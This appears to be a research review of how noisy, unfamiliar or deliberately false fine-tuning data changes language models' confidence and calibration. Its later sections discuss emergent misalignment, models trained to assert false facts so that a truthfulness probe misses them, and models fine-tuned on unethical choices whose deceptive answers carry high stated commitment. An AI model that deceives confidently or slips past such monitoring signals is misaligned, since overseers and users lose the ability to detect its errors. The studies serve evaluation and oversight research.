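On a three-option question whose clean labels all agree, random errors would not change an ideal model's most probable answer until two thirds of the labels were wrong. Laya, however, lost 3.4 points of accuracy with 20% random errors and 8.7 points with 40%. Limited data probably explains part of this loss. When Khan and Misri used only half the training examples, 20% random errors reduced accuracy by 5.6 points instead of 3.4.

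The paired errors did more harm, lowering accuracy by 7.4 points at a rate of 20%. One possible reason is that they bring the probabilities of the right option and its closest rival closer together. In the ideal model, 20% random errors on a twelve-option question shrink the gap between those two options by 22%. If the two options replace each other 20% of the time, the gap shrinks by 40%. The right option still has the higher probability in principle, but a model that learns from a limited sample is more likely to get the order wrong. Laya was less accurate with the paired errors than with 20% random errors, but its mean confidence was about the same.

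Paired errors are both more consistent and more plausible than random ones. Khan and Misri didn't test errors that always pick the same implausible option, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of consistency. They also chose the pairs using the test questions, which could exaggerate the harm. A simple word-frequency classifier they trained on the same labels lost 19.5 points with 40% random errors and 35.1 points with 40% paired errors. This is roughly what one would expect when a single wrong alternative makes up nearly half of the labels.

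Actual labelling errors may be closer to the paired kind than the random kind. A language model from a different family disagreed with the original labels on 37 test questions. Of these, 33 were choices among named options, and the model picked the paired option in about half of them. A more cautious count, which leaves out all the disputed questions when choosing the pairs, reduces this to a third, so the evidence is weak.

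*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found larger losses in models that generate text. The experiment compared GPT-2, Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) fine-tuned on noisy data with the same models fine-tuned on clean data. When 40% of the training labels were flipped in a task that classified reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2, from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2 and from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama 2. With two options, an ideal model would lose no accuracy until half the labels were wrong.

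The type of inconsistency mattered more than its amount. Typing errors and bad grammar in the prompts had little effect and sometimes coincided with a small improvement. Wrong target answers at the same rates usually did much more harm, although they barely affected translation by Llama 2. The scores were also erratic. On questions about a passage, Llama 2 scored 85.7 with clean answers, 79.0 with 20% of them replaced, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. More errors should not raise the score by 22 points, so variation between runs must be large.

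None of these scores measures confidence. But they show that fine-tuned models can fall well short of the ideal model, which keeps the right answer ranked first, so it would be unsafe to assume that they also keep the questions in the same order, as the ideal model does.

### The pairwise comparison and what it overstated

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on maths problems that each had one right and one wrong answer. At 86 million parameters, the models gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability when the wrong answers were random errors, and 48.8% when the wrong answers followed a single false rule. A model that simply matched how often each answer appeared in training would give the right answer 50%.

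Those figures are much less striking than the results of the usual test, which compares the probability per token of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. In that test, the same 86-million-parameter model gave the right answer a higher probability per token than the random error in 87.4% of pairs.

Pairwise comparisons can overstate a model's preference for the right answer because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over ten possible errors. The model is as likely to be wrong as right, but each error has a probability of only 0.05, so the right answer wins every pairwise comparison. Spreading the same 0.5 over more errors would widen the gap without changing the right answer's probability.

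Krestnikov avoided this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers his error generator could have produced, about twelve per problem. When he compared the right answer with only the error that appeared in the training data, the right answer held 77.6% of their combined probability, 27.6 points above 50%. Counting all the possible errors reduces that margin to 9.0 points.

He also varied the number of false rules in the training data while keeping right and wrong answers equally common. A small model of 3.5 million parameters preferred the right answer in 47% of pairs with one rule and 79% with two. The right answer's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the jump in pairs does not by itself show a sudden preference for truth.

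After these tests, Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of his paper. He had argued that the preference for right answers grows with the information needed to describe the false system, that models favour a coherent false rule over the truth, and that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every model size. The apparent preference for the false rule arose because its answers were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probability. When he used only answers of equal length, the right answer's share rose from 48.8% to 49.3%.

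The right answer's share against random errors was below 50% in every model smaller than 86 million parameters that he trained on this data. These models didn't necessarily prefer the errors, because small models also assign some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. In a related test, a model of 3.5 million parameters that had seen no errors still gave the right answer a share of only 64.1%.

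The corrected results fit the theory fairly well. With two random errors for every right answer, the models gave the right answer 44.9% of the probability, where frequency matching predicts 33.3%. With four errors, they gave it 36.1%, against a prediction of 20%. So the models follow label frequencies but give the right answer modestly more probability than its frequency predicts. Because the errors are scattered, 36% can still be more than any single wrong answer receives.

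The spread of errors matters for accuracy, even though it made the pairwise test misleading. When the models always chose the most probable token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a coherent false rule.

In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear, and scored all the models against the same set of possible errors. In a model with 474 million parameters, the right answer received 54.9% of the probability when errors were random and 43.4% when a single digit in the problem determined the error. In the second case, the right answer was still more probable than the error that the digit determined, so the model hadn't simply adopted the false answers. The lower share could also mean that the model had become less confident in its arithmetic, and Krestnikov's saved data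 can't rule this out.

One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception to the pattern for coherent errors. The right answer prevailed over it, at 55.6%. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

None of these results shows how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Contradictory facts in different styles

A pretrained model may already favour some sources over others before it is fine-tuned. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people, each with two conflicting sets of facts. In one comparison, five newspaper-style texts gave one version and five novel-style texts gave the other.

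After training, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9% of test pairs, even though both versions had appeared equally often. It gave correctly spelled texts a higher probability than misspelled ones in 59.5% of pairs. Newspapers and scientific reports came out about even, at 50.3%. This is a pairwise test, but each fact had only one competing version, so scattered errors are not a problem here.

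Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to trust styles whose content usually agrees with other texts. To test this, they attributed the biographies to made-up newspapers and varied how often other texts supported each newspaper's facts. The models' preference between newspapers was close to 50% when support was equal, and it shifted towards the newspaper that other texts supported more often.

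In the retailer's case, the old 14-day return window might appear in formal emails and the new 30-day window in hurried chat messages. A model fine-tuned on both could lean towards the outdated rule because the emails are written more formally. Its confidence would then reflect something other than the share of labels for each rule, and this distortion could vary in size by topic. However, the experiment can't show whether confidence predicts correctness, because the people in these biographies are fictional and neither version is right.

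### Fine-tuning on noisy human behaviour

Inconsistent labels don't always make confidence worse. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, trained models to predict whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment. The models saw a reader's earlier reactions but not the article under discussion. Two readers with similar histories may react differently to the same comment, so the labels conflict in ways that can't be explained by the information in the prompt.

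Two Ministral 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, were fine-tuned for one pass over 57,185 reactions and tested on 13,759 reactions from other readers. Confidence was the probability a model gave its predicted reaction. In the larger model, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 53.6% to 75.8% and reduced expected calibration error from 20.0% to 0.6%. Average confidence rose from 74.9% to 78.3% on correct predictions and fell from 72.0% to 66.2% on wrong ones. The smaller model improved in the same way.

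Schwager and colleagues also report that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) rose from 0.59 to 0.83. This AUROC measures whether likes receive a higher "like" probability than dislikes, so it differs from the AUROC used to measure informativeness. A model can separate likes from dislikes well even if its confidence is a poor guide to which of its predictions are wrong.

The missing figure can be estimated by considering a model whose confidence scores are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Its accuracy would be 75%, and its average confidence would be 0.778 on correct predictions and 0.667 on wrong ones, all very close to the fine-tuned model's results. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions would be about 0.72, and its selective accuracy at 50% coverage would be 87.5%. So the fine-tuned model's confidence was probably quite informative, despite its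 noisy training labels.

Most of the improvement probably came from learning the task, since before fine-tuning the model was less accurate than a simple count of each reader's past likes, which scored 59.0%. There is also no clean version of the data to compare with, so the improvement doesn't show that noise helps.

Both this result and the underconfidence that Khan and Misri found occur because the models match the frequencies in their training labels, though the two findings seem to conflict. The Luxembourgish test labels are as noisy as the training labels, so matching those frequencies produces good calibration. Laya's test labels were clean, so the same behaviour looked like underconfidence. If Khan and Misri had tested Laya on labels with the same error rate as its training data, it would have looked a few points overconfident.

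The result a company sees therefore depends on how it checks the model. If its test questions come from the same unreliable records as its training data, the model's confidence may seem well calibrated even though it is too low for the true answers.

### Selective error when one class has more errors

Nagaraj and colleagues measured selective error directly, but in small models that predict medical outcomes. In one experiment they took a clinical dataset of 15,254 records and changed 20% of the positive labels to negative, leaving the negative labels unchanged. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on this data. They then withheld its least certain predictions and measured the error rate of the rest against the true labels.

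One study compared the model's own probability with a score called ambiguity. To compute this score, the researchers assumed a noise rate, guessed at random which labels were wrong, corrected those labels and trained a new model. They repeated this many times and counted how often the new model disagreed with the corrected label. When they withheld the 40% of predictions ranked least reliable, the selective error (the error rate on the remaining predictions) was 6.6% lower when ranking by ambiguity than when ranking by the model's probability.

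In theory, label errors that affect only one class can reorder confidence scores. The result is consistent with this, because the noisy model's own probability was not the best available ranking. But Nagaraj and colleagues show no selective error curve for a model trained on clean labels, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness came from the label errors. Their ambiguity score also used a noisy label for each test case, information that the model's probability lacked.

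Another of their experiments avoids that advantage by using a score that needs no label for the test case. They trained a model on 992 laboratory results to predict which DNA experiments would succeed, and scored each prediction by how often the retrained models disagreed with the original. When they used this score to choose which 20% of predictions to withhold, the success rate among the rest was 10.7% higher than when they used the model's own probability. This suggests that some of the information that the probability loses through noisy training can be recovered, at least when one knows roughly how often the labels are wrong.

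Noisy labels can also hide a model's errors. In the clinical dataset, 5.8% of the model's predictions on its training data were wrong but agreed with a wrong label. When 40% of the positive labels were wrong, this rose to 18.8%. A company that measured selective accuracy against such labels would count these predictions as correct.

### Effects on the level and the ranking

There is fairly strong evidence that scattered contradictions change the level of confidence. Laya's mean confidence fell by 11 points at a noise rate that left accuracy unchanged, and further increases in noise lowered it by roughly the predicted amount. The cause is uncertain because the calibration data was corrupted, but both possible causes come from the wrong labels.

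The evidence on ranking is indirect and mixed. Accuracy fell sooner than it would in an ideal model, so the ranking may be worse too. But the answers Laya stopped getting right first were the ones the clean model was least sure of, and the Ministral models' confidence was informative after training on labels that often conflicted. The most plausible reading is that contradictions spread evenly across a reasonably large dataset affect the level of confidence much more than its ranking. There is less reason to expect this when the errors are concentrated in one topic or class, as in the clinical data.

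Khan and Misri could test part of this without training another model, because they saved the probabilities for every test question. AUROC at each noise level would show whether correct answers still tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones. With 1,065 questions and about 140 errors, an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so they could detect a large fall but not a small one. Detecting a small one would take more test questions and several training runs with noisy labels, with clean labels for the temperature scaling.

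## Experiments with answers the model does not know or does not believe

The wrong labels in Khan and Misri's experiment contradicted other labels in the same dataset. Training answers can also contradict what the model believed before fine-tuning. Researchers can question the model first, then compare the effects of training on answers it already gave, answers it didn't know and answers it believed were false. If conflict with prior knowledge makes confidence less informative, training on answers the model already gave should do the least damage.

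### Answers the model already knew

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for calibration in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They sampled Llama 3 8B's answers to the training questions of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, to see which questions it could already answer. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from only unknown questions to only known ones, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. All the target answers came from the test's answer key, so the sets differed in how much was new to the model, not in whether the answers were right.

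ECE was higher when the training set contained more known questions, both on OpenBookQA and on two other tests of science and maths. Replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made calibration worse. The pattern also appeared in Llama 2 13B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. During training on known questions, test accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, while confidence kept rising. During training on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

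After 600 steps, AUROC was 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions and 0.77 for the one trained on known questions. The model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% on both right and wrong answers. AUROC here probably measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, as it does elsewhere in this report, because Wang and colleagues describe a confidence gap between right and wrong answers. However, they present the figures as evidence about detecting unfamiliar inputs. The result is a single comparison on one model, and they don't report how much AUROC varied between runs.

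These findings count against the simple claim that conflict makes a model's confidence less informative. When a model doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, it usually picks another option, so the correct label contradicts it. Training on such labels improved calibration and probably improved the ranking. However, these labels corrected the model's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show what false labels would do.

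The way the researchers selected the questions may explain part of the effect. Suppose a model gets 80% of a company's questions right, and the developer fine-tunes it only on those. The model's first choice is always correct in this training set, so training pushes the probability of that choice toward one. On new questions the first choice is still wrong about a fifth of the time, so the model is now overconfident. The training set also contains no mistakes from which the model could learn where its first choice tends to fail. If this explanation is right, the harm comes from leaving out the questions the model gets wrong, not from training on answers it already knows.

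Deleting known questions from an ordinary training set does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on the ARC-Challenge science test but got worse on OpenBookQA.

They propose a different remedy, CogCalib, which keeps all the data but adds a penalty against high confidence on examples the model already knows. For each example, the loss becomes

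$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is the penalty and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The switch $I$ is 1 if the model's loss on the target answer is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The software updates the threshold as the model learns.

With label smoothing, a common penalty, CogCalib cut ECE on OpenBookQA from 11.2% to 2.5%, whereas temperature scaling reached only 9.9%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.6%. Across all the tasks, Wang and colleagues report an average ECE reduction of 57% for Llama 3 8B. They do not report how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones after CogCalib. The penalty applies to the examples the model finds easiest, so it could narrow the confidence gap between right and wrong answers even while ECE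 falls.

### Unfamiliar questions and the blind guess

A model can't look up an answer it never learned, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that fine-tuned models learn a "blind guess" of this kind and fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. They define it as the single distribution over answers that minimises the total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

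$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer to example $i$. For supervised fine-tuning, the solution gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Theory predicts the same frequency matching for repeated copies of one question, but here the frequencies are taken across all unfamiliar questions.

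Kang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two versions of MMLU. They called a question unfamiliar if the original model gave the correct answer a low probability. In the first version, the target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

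The second model's confidence on unfamiliar questions is therefore about twice as high as the first's, but if the true answers are spread evenly, both models are right about a quarter of the time. The first model's confidence of 25% is accurate and puts these answers at the bottom of the ranking, where a reviewer will see them. At 50%, the second model's confidence is too high and could place blind guesses above answers that have some basis in its training. Within the unfamiliar group, either model's confidence is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because every question gets nearly the same distribution.

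A company could produce this problem without any contradictory records. Suppose a retailer's training data includes many products that the model has never encountered, and the answer in nearly all of those records is "30 days". The model may then answer "30 days" with high confidence when asked about another unfamiliar product, because that answer was common in the records. Whether it is right depends on how closely the new product resembles the old ones.

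On TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer, Kang and colleagues compared three sets of target answers. When all the targets were correct answers, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When they replaced the targets for unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model used that phrase more often on unfamiliar test questions. In a control, they gave the same number of "I don't know" targets to randomly chosen questions, and the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on familiarity.

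The TriviaQA experiments counted types of response and did not measure confidence. A model guessing blindly on an open question would presumably give each of many names a low probability. If so, token probability could still reveal a made-up answer even when its wording sounds confident.

An experiment with reward models tests a confidence signal more directly. These models read a question and a proposed answer and predict whether the answer is correct, much as P(True) does. Kang and colleagues trained them on an even mix of correct and incorrect answers to familiar questions, but for unfamiliar questions they gave some models only correct answers and others only incorrect ones. On unfamiliar test questions, each model's predictions drifted towards the label it had seen for unfamiliar questions in training, regardless of whether the proposed answer was correct. Correctness scores can therefore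 be highest on the questions least familiar to the model. This could happen at the retailer if its quality team had only ever recorded approvals for new product lines.

All these experiments used one model. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, of which there are many.

### Training a model to flag what it doesn't know

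If unfamiliar answers teach a model to guess, a developer could remove them from the training data or teach the model to flag them. Wu, Ni and colleagues tried both in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025). They split long, human-written answers into claims and used Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities to estimate the model's certainty about each one. They marked the least certain quarter of the claims as uncertain.

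When a model was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on a tenth of the main dataset, 56.5% of the claims in its biographies were true. With the whole dataset, this fell to 50.2%. When uncertain claims were deleted before fine-tuning, adding more data instead made the biographies more truthful, though less helpful.

An alternative, uncertainty-aware instruction tuning (UNIT), leaves each training answer unchanged and adds a "reflection" listing the claims the model is unsure of. After training, the model has to write such a list for its new answers.

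The models learned to report their uncertainty to some extent. Wu and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, which averages how often the reflection included an uncertain claim and how often it left out a certain one. Guessing would score 50%. The UNIT models scored between 51% and 72%, with the lowest results when few training examples contained a reflection. But the reflections' balanced accuracy at identifying false claims was only 50.5% to 54.7%.

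Balanced accuracy equals AUROC for a signal with two values, flagged or not flagged, so the reflections had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55 for identifying wrong claims. Much of this weakness was in the signal the models learned to copy, since the underlying probability score reached a balanced accuracy of only about 62% even with the best possible threshold. The experiment shows how hard it is to teach this kind of flag, but Wu and colleagues did not compare the probability score before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether unfamiliar data damaged an existing signal.

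Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, retested the approach of deleting uncertain claims on Qwen 3 4B and confirmed that it reduced false statements. They also ran a better-controlled experiment that varied only the share of known claims in the answers and kept the prompts, the numbers of answers (1,777) and refusals (302), and the training settings the same. A claim counted as known if the original model could recall it when asked differently worded questions. They tested each model on 500 varied subjects and 500 biographies.

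| Known claims in training answers | Supported claims, varied subjects | Supported claims, biographies | Refusals, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 of 500 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 of 500 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 of 500 |

The percentages of supported claims cover only the answers the model gave, so they are a form of selective accuracy in which refusals determine the coverage. For biographies, the model trained on known claims answered 57% of requests and the one trained on unknown claims answered 99%. Becker and colleagues attribute a closely related model's higher scores to a more cautious policy, not to greater factual accuracy at equal coverage. A fair comparison would leave out the second model's 210 or so least confident biographies.

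The refusals fit the blind-guess account. All three models were trained on 302 refusals. In the set with only known claims, refusals were the main response to unfamiliar material, so a model could learn to refuse when it didn't know the answer. In the set with only unknown claims, the other 1,777 examples paired unfamiliar material with a full answer, and the trained model's refusals almost disappeared. It is harder to explain why making half the claims unknown did as much harm as making all of them unknown. Becker and colleagues also did not control for the length of the training answers, which differed somewhat.

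A model can refuse more often without getting better at choosing which questions to refuse. Becker and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with their main method, which removes every claim the model couldn't recall, on three tests with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Because the numbers are equal, accuracy at refusing the right questions is also the AUROC of refusal as a signal. With their method, it fell from 72.6% to 70.8% on one test and rose from 66.1% to 69.9% and from 63.3% to 65.9% on the other two. The model trained this way refused many more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones.

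Wang and colleagues found that training on unknown answers improved calibration, while Wu and Becker found that it made models less truthful. Both results can be true. On a multiple-choice test, a model has to pick an answer, and the probability it gives that answer shows how sure it is. In free text, it can learn to write detailed claims about anything. More of those claims could be false, but the false ones could still have lower probabilities than the true ones. None of the three studies measured token confidence on such claims before and after training.

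### Answers the model held to be false

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that contradicted the models' own beliefs. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on questions about school maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. To create these answers, they prompted the model to write wrong ones, then had it rewrite each one three times to make it more wrong. Another language model scored how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. A set of correct answers served as the control.

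In examples from a smaller model, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at level one, in London at level three and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at level five. The levels are only approximate, since London is not obviously more wrong than Madrid.

They compared what the model wrote with two other measures of what it believed. One was a multiple-choice question offering the true answer and one false answer from each level. They rotated the options through every position so that a preference for a particular letter couldn't affect the result. The other was a linear truthfulness probe, which scores any statement as true or false instead of predicting whether the model's own answer is right.

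| Reading | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers to new questions | No comparison reported | About as wrong as the training answers |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | Prefer the true answer, more clearly over wronger alternatives | Still prefer the true answer |
| Truthfulness probe | Separates true from false, more clearly for wronger answers | Separates them less well as the training answers get wronger |

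A model trained to say that the Eiffel Tower is in London would tend to write similar errors about other landmarks. It would still give the true location the highest probability when offered it among several options. The probe would score the true and false locations as more alike than before.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues treat this disagreement as an internal inconsistency in which the model states answers that it does not believe. The change of format could also explain it. Fine-tuning used open questions with full-sentence answers, while the test lists the true answer as an option and requires a single letter. Training may have changed what the model writes in the familiar format but had little effect on which letter it chooses. Comparing the probabilities of the true and false sentences as replies to the original open question would help to distinguish these explanations.

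The researchers mainly measured misalignment. They asked each fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to its training topic and had automated judges count the misaligned replies. For maths, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four domains, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. The correlation was above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another. This doesn't show that disbelief itself caused the misalignment, because very wrong answers are also stranger in other ways.

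The study also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations along a direction the researchers call overconfidence, and that the shift was larger when the data was more wrong. This direction represents a character trait in the model's replies. The shift suggests that the replies became more assured, but it doesn't measure whether the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

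### One false fact as an instruction or a story

Developers seldom train models on thousands of absurd answers, but they do update individual facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore chose 12 facts that the original model clearly treated as true, such as that the United Kingdom voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. They trained a separate model on the false version of each fact.

The researchers produced the false answers in two ways. In the instructed version, they prompted the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, using a particular false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. In the immersive version, the prompt described a world where the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They deleted these prompts before fine-tuning. Both training sets therefore contain the same false claim in answers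 to ordinary questions, but the immersive answers come from a coherent story.

To measure how much of the original belief survived, they applied the truthfulness probe to true and false statements about the fact and computed

$$b = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average probe score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A positive value means that the probe still rates the true version higher.

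All the models trained on instructed answers asserted the false fact. The more strongly the probe still detected the true fact, the more misaligned the models were, with a correlation of 0.96 on one question set and 0.77 on the other. With so few facts, the 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.3 to 0.9. The 0.96 appears to leave out the false fact about Pluto, which produced more misalignment than expected from the pattern.

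The immersive version caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. It also left most models with a negative $b$, which means the probe now rated the false version as more true.

This ordering may be reversed for error detection. A company that used the probe to check answers could still catch many of the errors from instructed training, because the probe rates the true version higher. After immersive training, the company would usually approve the errors. The coherent story seems to produce a better-behaved model whose mistake is harder to detect with the probe. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test this use of the probe, but these predictions follow from the sign of $b$.

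The study's two experiments also agree less than its conclusion suggests. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, misalignment was highest where the probe separated true from false least, but in the experiment with single facts, it was highest where the probe separated them most. The evidence that the model still believes the truth comes from multiple-choice probabilities in the first experiment and from the probe in the second.

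### What the disagreement means for confidence

None of these misalignment figures measures selective accuracy. A model could give hostile replies to most open questions and still be more confident in its right factual answers than in its wrong ones. Selective accuracy would also reveal little on the topic of the false training data, because if nearly everything the model writes there is false, no ordering of its answers can yield an accurate subset.

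The better test is on other topics, where the model still gets many answers right. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran part of this test to check that their models had kept their general knowledge. For two of the single facts, they scored the models on 1,140 MMLU questions using the probabilities of the answer letters, and accuracy stayed within about a point of the original model's. The same probabilities would give an AUROC for each model, and comparing models trained on the true and false versions of a fact would provide the matched control that most of this literature lacks.

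Whether the false answers themselves are flagged for review depends on which signal a company uses. Token probability and agreement between samples would probably be high for a false answer in the trained style, so neither would flag it. A multiple-choice check that included the true answer would expose the conflict. The probe might also expose it, depending on how the training data presented the falsehood.

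However, such a conflict can also occur when the answer is correct, because a genuine update contradicts what the model learned earlier just as a false fact does. Suppose the retailer's model had firmly learned the old 14-day return window, and the company then fine-tuned it on the new 30-day rule. The model might write "30 days" while its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured "14 days". A system that treated this disagreement as low confidence would send the correct answer to a reviewer.

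## Experiments with misaligned and deliberately false training answers

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as code with undisclosed security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use the term only for bad behavior that falls outside the subject of the training data and isn't simply a loss of ability.

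The bad answers in misaligned or deliberately false training data usually agree with one another, so they don't teach the model to spread its probability over alternatives. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a model on transcripts from agents who talked customers out of refunds they were owed. The model may learn to refuse refunds in a firm tone. If reviewers see only low-confidence answers, they will see these refusals only if the confidence score still drops when the answer is wrong, rather than rising with the firm tone.

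### Belief and commitment

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, separated these two possibilities by having models give two ratings of stated confidence for each answer. The first, belief, rates how likely the answer is to be factually correct. The second, commitment, rates how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged. For each rating, the model chooses one of ten phrases, such as "almost certainly incorrect" or "very strong defense", and the researchers convert the phrase to a number between 0.05 and 0.95.

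In one example, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered a question about how to make customers believe that a counterfeit luxury item was authentic. It recommended describing the item's luxurious look without naming a brand. It rated its commitment to this answer at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05. If asked only "How confident are you?", it might give either number.

The researchers used three sets of prompts. ThoughtCrime has 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, DeceptionBench has 300 scenarios that give the model a motive to mislead, and MASK has 334 prompts about known facts and disinformation. A second language model, GPT-5-Nano, checked each answer and the reasoning behind it for deception. Its labels matched human judgments well, with an F1 score of 0.92 for deceptive answers, where 1 is perfect. They matched the judgments of three other language models less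 well, with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.39 and 0.63.

When models were prompted to answer falsely, average belief in the flagged answers never exceeded 0.12, while average commitment ranged from about 0.2 to 0.85. For Qwen on ThoughtCrime, adding an instruction to express maximum certainty raised commitment from 0.44 to 0.85 but left belief close to 0.06. The wording may have contributed to this difference, because the instruction was to use the highest "confidence category", and the required output format labelled the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence". The models may therefore have applied the instruction only to commitment.

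The meaning of "factually correct" is also unclear for many of these prompts. A marketing plan or a decision about which of two patients to treat first is neither true nor false. A low belief rating for such an answer may reflect disapproval rather than doubt.

### Qwen after training on misaligned choices

Asad and colleagues tested how misaligned training affects these ratings by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 22,616 dilemmas in which the target answer was always the unethical option. The examples contained no instruction to deceive and no confidence ratings. Three repeats of the training produced nearly identical models.

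The table gives the results for a neutral prompt, which contains no instruction to answer falsely or persuasively. Token probability is the average probability of the tokens the model produced.

| Test prompts | Change in commitment | Change in belief | Token probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime | +0.075 | +0.029 | 0.631, 0.677 |
| DeceptionBench | +0.098 | 0.000 | 0.604, 0.632 |
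| MASK | +0.106 | +0.002 | 0.656, 0.674 |

Commitment rose on all three sets, while belief barely changed. Among answers that the monitor flagged both before and after training, the share with commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK. Belief was less stable under other prompts. When the prompt asked for a correct answer in a persuasive style, average belief on DeceptionBench fell by 0.092.

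The changes in the table cover both honest and deceptive answers, so at least part of the rise in commitment may be a general shift in how the model rates itself. The token probabilities are even less specific because they average over the whole response, including the reasoning and the ratings. The fine-tuned model also wrote shorter responses (376 tokens instead of 540 on DeceptionBench). Asad and colleagues interpret the rise as a broad change in how the model writes.

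Qwen's average belief on DeceptionBench stayed the same after training because its belief in unflagged answers rose while its belief in flagged answers fell. Among the answers that the researchers later had it rate again, belief averaged 0.80 for unflagged answers and 0.36 for flagged ones before training, and 0.86 and 0.21 after. The gap also widened, from 0.31 to 0.45, when the model rated the same answers in a new conversation that showed only the question and the answer, and the gap in P(True) widened from 0.30 to 0.57. The samples differ somewhat, with 215 usable answers before training and 286 after.

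The same tendency shows in how well each signal separated flagged from unflagged answers across all the prompts. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after the misaligned training, where a high value means that flagged answers had lower confidence:

| Signal | ThoughtCrime | DeceptionBench | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.80, 0.82 |
| Commitment | 0.88, 0.78 | 0.79, 0.73 | 0.64, 0.65 |
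| P(True) | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.81, 0.96 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| Token probability | 0.53, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.68 | 0.64, 0.75 |

Only commitment became clearly less informative about deception, and only on two of the three sets. Asking this model how firmly it would defend an answer would have given a company less warning of deception than before, while asking how likely the answer was to be true would have given as much warning as before.

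Asad and colleagues report no control trained on acceptable answers, so the misaligned content may not have caused any of these changes. Proskurina and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning can also raise stated confidence. Every dilemma also has an ethical option, so a matched control would use the same prompts with that option as the target.

The rise in commitment could matter even when a person reviews the answers. The researchers showed annotators two deceptive answers to the same prompt, one from the original Qwen and one from the fine-tuned version, and asked which was more likely to influence their own decision. In 37 of 47 comparisons with a clear choice, the annotators picked the answer with the higher commitment rating. The two answers also differed in wording and content, so commitment may not explain their choices.

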